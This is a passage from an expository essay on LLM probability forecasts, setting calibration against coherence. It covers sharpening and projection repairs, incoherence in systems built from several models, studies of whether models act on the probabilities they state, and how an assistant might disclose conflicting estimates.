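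Software can run into the same problem without anyone noticing. In an example from Kato, a program uses two separate answers to route customers' messages. It sends a message to billing if a refund request is likely enough, and to first-line support if some other request is likely enough. With a threshold of 50%, answers of 60% and 59% send the message to both departments, and answers of 45% and 40% send it to neither. Li and colleagues therefore advise against mixing question forms in one decision rule, and against treating separate yes/no answers about a set of options as a probability distribution.

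Some choices among exclusive options don't depend on the total of the probabilities. Suppose the company can prepare for only one winner, and the right preparation saves \$100,000 if Adams wins or \$400,000 if Baker wins. Under the sharpened answers, the expected savings are \$66,900 from preparing for Adams and \$51,900 from preparing for Baker. Dividing the three probabilities by their total raises both figures by the same factor, so the company still prepares for Adams. Projection instead gives about \$72,000 for Adams and \$72,500 for Baker, so the company would prepare for Baker. Both repairs are coherent, and only evidence about outcomes could show which one to follow.

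Plans with several steps are more sensitive, because errors in the steps' probabilities multiply. Suppose a project needs four steps to succeed, and the model gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The project then has a $0.8^4$, or 41%, chance of success. Sharpening with slope $\sqrt{3}$ raises each step to 92% and their product to 71%. But if the company asks about the whole project, a coherent model gives 41%, and the same sharpening lowers that to 35%. A company that requires a 50% chance would go ahead if it sharpened the step probabilities but cancel if it sharpened the probability for the whole project.

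Making the model's answer about the whole project agree with its answers about the steps wouldn't be enough here. If steps the model rates at 92% succeed 85% of the time, the project's chance of success is 52% instead of 71%, so a 7-point calibration error in each step becomes a 19-point error in the plan.

### Systems built from several components

Some systems divide a problem among several models or tools. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, shows how such a system can contradict itself even when each component is coherent. In one test, four specialist models each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest US AI startup listing of 2026. The models weren't told that the four sectors, which included "other", covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 250%.

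Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent system only when no logical relation links the questions that different components answer. Suppose one component gives Adams a 67% chance of winning and a 33% chance of losing, and another gives Baker 60% and 40%. Each pair sums to 100%, but Adams and Baker can't both win, so their chances of winning can't total 127%. Any such relation allows this failure, because some set of answers will satisfy every component's own rules and still violate the relation. The system can avoid this by having every component answer every question coherently and then averaging the answers, but that multiplies the number of questions by the number of components.

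How large the contradiction becomes depends on how much the components disagree. For a partition with $m$ options, if the system picks a component at random for each option, the expected squared distance from the coherent set is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon^*)^2\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Var}_j,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_j$ is the variance of the components' answers about option $j$. If the answers about each of four options have a standard deviation of 10 points, the total will typically miss 100% by 20 points. In Kotawala's experiments, the prediction came within 7% of the measured value for partitions, negations and disjunctions, and was about 20% too high for conjunctions.

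Those experiments used four mid-sized models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Kotawala made each model's answers to a set of related questions coherent, then assigned each question to a randomly chosen model and combined the answers. The combination was incoherent for 94% of partitions, 66% of negation pairs, 43% of disjunctions and 33% of conjunctions. With stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average distance from coherence on partitions fell by 39%, but 98% of partitions were still incoherent. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four different models, 22% to 60% of the incoherence remained, depending on the type of relation.

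Random assignment is a simplification, since real systems choose which component gets each question. When a language model made that choice on 20 partitions, the average distance was about half that under random assignment, but none of the 20 was coherent.

To measure the loss from incoherence, Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a stake among the statements in proportion to their probabilities. In the 1,252 sets where exactly one statement came true, projecting the probabilities onto coherent ones first increased the share on the true statement by a geometric average of about 18%. For bettors whose staking rules already made the probabilities coherent, the gain was under 1% and could have been due to chance. The gain was greatest on partitions, but staking in proportion there already amounts to dividing the probabilities by their total, so the experiment compares two repairs instead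 of measuring the loss from having none.

Asking the models to fix the incoherence worked only partly. The unrepaired partitions had an average incoherence score of 0.214. Telling each specialist about the other options reduced it to 0.066, and having another model combine the answers reduced it to 0.028. Adding web search results made the answers slightly less coherent. Projection removed the incoherence completely in about a millisecond, but Kotawala supplied it with the exact logical relations, which a system that passes free text between components would first have to work out.

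### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

An assistant that acts for a user might not use its stated probabilities at all. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* with four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. A model read a patient's details and gave the probability of the condition. In a separate session, it read the same details and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

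A doctor might reasonably defer at 30% or at 5%, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the researchers needed a test that works however bad those mistakes are. Their test checks whether the patient's true condition helps predict the model's choice once the stated probability is known. The true condition shouldn't help if the choice depends only on that probability and random noise. If a model gives 40% to a hundred patients but diagnoses mostly those who are really ill, its choices must reflect information missing from the 40%.

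For all 16 combinations of model and task, the true condition carried extra information about the choice. The effect was often small, and adding the true condition improved predictions of the choice by 0% to 23%. In 12 of the 16, some improvement remained after Yamin and colleagues also gave the predictor the patient's details. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't change the result, because a pointwise map gives the same new probability to every patient who was given 40%.

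GPT-5 with high reasoning was the only model whose choices always moved in the right direction as its stated probability rose. But no model, including this one, was consistently better than the others on a test of the law of total probability, which follows from the probability axioms.

Older models did worse at betting. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open Metaculus questions, then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives 50% should bet that the event will happen. Treating the market as evidence might justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the other side. Each model bet in the direction its own probability implied at most 79% of the time.

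When Pal and colleagues read confidence from the models' logits, the better-calibrated models tended to bet further from their stated probabilities, with rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for two betting goals. With verbalized confidence, the correlations were weakly positive. Seven models are too few to establish a correlation of that size in either direction, but the results give no reason to assume that calibrating a model's statements will calibrate its actions. An operator who wants actions to follow the recalibrated probabilities can have software calculate the action from them instead of asking the model to choose.

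### The case for putting calibration first

Most people who ask an assistant about an election see a single probability, and nobody is trying to make a Dutch book against it. If they use it to make one decision, they benefit from its being calibrated, but not from its coherence with other probabilities.

TypeSafe, the developer of Jev, took a similar position. Kato reports that its documentation called the model calibrated but advised users not to expect arithmetic identities to hold between separate questions. In one of the documentation's examples, the probabilities for a question and its negation summed to 119%. In another, the model gave 22% when asked for a single probability, but gave "yes" only 1% when the question offered a choice between "yes" and "no". A later revision removed these examples. Li and colleagues cite further guidance from TypeSafe against reusing a threshold tuned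 on one question format with another. In the second example, a program with a 10% threshold would act on the single-probability answer but not on the yes/no answer.

Kato points out that even a calibrated model can need this advice, since calibration makes answers coherent only on average. But Jev's separate answers about three mutually exclusive labels totalled 114% on average, which is also evidence that Jev is not calibrated on those questions.

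The case also depends on the correction suiting the questions users ask. The correction fitted to Polymarket and Metaculus made Qwen3-32B's forecasts on Kalshi less calibrated, and an operator without outcomes for its own users' questions might never find out if the same happened to its forecasts.

### The case for putting coherence first

Contradictory answers can't all be right, and an operator can find them before any outcome is known, even for a kind of question with no track record.

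Coherence also allows some improvements that calibration doesn't. Kato considers what an operator can safely change without outcome data. If the operator knows how a set of questions is logically related, projecting the answers onto the nearest coherent probabilities never raises their total Brier penalty. With a single uncertain question, the operator needs outcomes to make a correction, because the original answer might have been right and any change might raise the expected penalty.

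But Kotawala warns that users may trust repaired answers too much, since these can be confidently wrong on the problems where the components disagree most. Kotawala recommends reporting the distance from coherence together with calibration results.

A more basic objection is that the requirement to be coherent may not apply to language models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (*Are Language Models Rational?*, 2024) accept this objection for models trained only to predict text. People's beliefs should be coherent because they are meant to represent a world without contradictions, but a text predictor is meant to represent its training data. If half of that text asserts a claim and half denies it, contradictory answers may be the correct result.

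Hofweber and colleagues argue that this changes once developers train a model to be truthful. Truth is then a standard for the model's internal states, which on their account makes those states beliefs. They measure the strength of a belief from the token probabilities of affirmative and negative replies, much as Li and colleagues do for yes/no questions. The strengths for a claim and its negation may not sum to 1, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that they should, because a theorem shows that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens.

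They also raise a difficulty for their own view. Human raters reward answers they believe, which may not be true, so it's unclear how closely training on their ratings ties a model to the truth. And a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is held to two standards, matching the text and being truthful, so its contradictions could be failures of reasoning or accurate reproductions of the text.

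The theorem about scores applies to any list of probabilities, including one that a committee or a spreadsheet produces, so an operator doesn't have to settle whether models have beliefs. If an assistant's probabilities are meant to be accurate, incoherent ones fall short of that purpose.

### Adjusting related answers together

A third position is that operators should recalibrate related answers as a group, so that they don't have to choose between calibration and coherence. Kotawala combined projection with Platt scaling fitted separately for each model and type of relation. The average Brier score fell for every combination, by 0.037 on the question sets from Paleka and colleagues and by 0.046 on Polymarket partitions. Kotawala attributes the improvement to calibration, which suggests the two corrections can support each other.

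Some forecasting products already ask related questions together. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions* explains how to request probabilities that must sum to 100% for a list of exclusive options, or probabilities for a series of thresholds, such as the chance that oil will rise above \$80, \$90 or \$100. It warns against listing "under \$100" and "under \$120" as exclusive options. These overlap, so forcing their probabilities to sum to 100% distorts both. Leaving out an "other" option is another common mistake.

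This approach suits software that declares all its questions in advance, which a person who asks an assistant only about Adams doesn't do.

### Whose estimate is a recalibrated number?

When an operator changes a model's 60% to 67%, the 67% is the operator's estimate, based on the model's answer and past record. Hofweber and colleagues discuss a related case in which developers edit a model directly to change one of its beliefs. They regard the edit as something that happens to the model, not as reasoning by it. Recalibration after the answer is even further from reasoning, because it leaves the model's internal states unchanged.

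That doesn't make it a worse estimate. If a doctor is known to be optimistic, a patient would rather have the doctor's opinion corrected for that optimism. But the explanation given with the number may no longer fit it. If the model wrote that the polls and the economy together point to 60%, an assistant that keeps this explanation but prints 67% gives the user reasons for a different figure. The assistant could instead say that the model's estimate was 60% and that similar estimates have proved too cautious.

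Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model's beliefs should be coherent however it came to have them, so a model should still be coherent after an edit. By the same reasoning, the operator would be responsible for the coherence of recalibrated answers, including the 15-point shortfall in the sharpened election forecast.

### What to disclose when answers conflict

An assistant can disclose a conflict only if the system has found one. If it answers "Will Adams win?" in a separate session and checks nothing else, it can offer only a general warning like TypeSafe's. A system that generates related questions will sometimes find that its answers disagree. After sharpening, the direct answer gives Adams 67%, while the answers about Baker and Clark leave 82% for Adams, so at least one of those figures must be 7 points or more from the truth.

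Kotawala says a system can then record the conflict for an operator, repair the answers before passing them on, or refuse to act and escalate. In the betting simulation, escalating whenever the distance from coherence exceeded about 0.15 would have flagged a quarter of the bets and caught 91% of the most costly ones. But the user learns nothing from any of these options. If the assistant silently repairs the answers and replies "72%", the user can't tell whether the model's original answers agreed.

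OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance for their models supports saying more. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, offered a rule of thumb that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, convey no more or less confidence than it has, and volunteer information the user would probably want. These passages concern the confidence of individual claims, not whether answers in different conversations are consistent, but they still apply when the system has detected a conflict.

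Under OpenAI's rule of thumb, the assistant should mention the conflict when it could change the user's decision. A company that will act if Adams's chance exceeds 50% would act at 67%, 72% or 82%, so mentioning the disagreement would only distract it. If the company's threshold is 75%, it needs to know that the direct answer is below the threshold and the implied answer is above it. The assistant often won't know the threshold, and then the simplest honest reply is to give 72% as its best estimate and add that different ways of asking the question produced figures from 67% to 82%.
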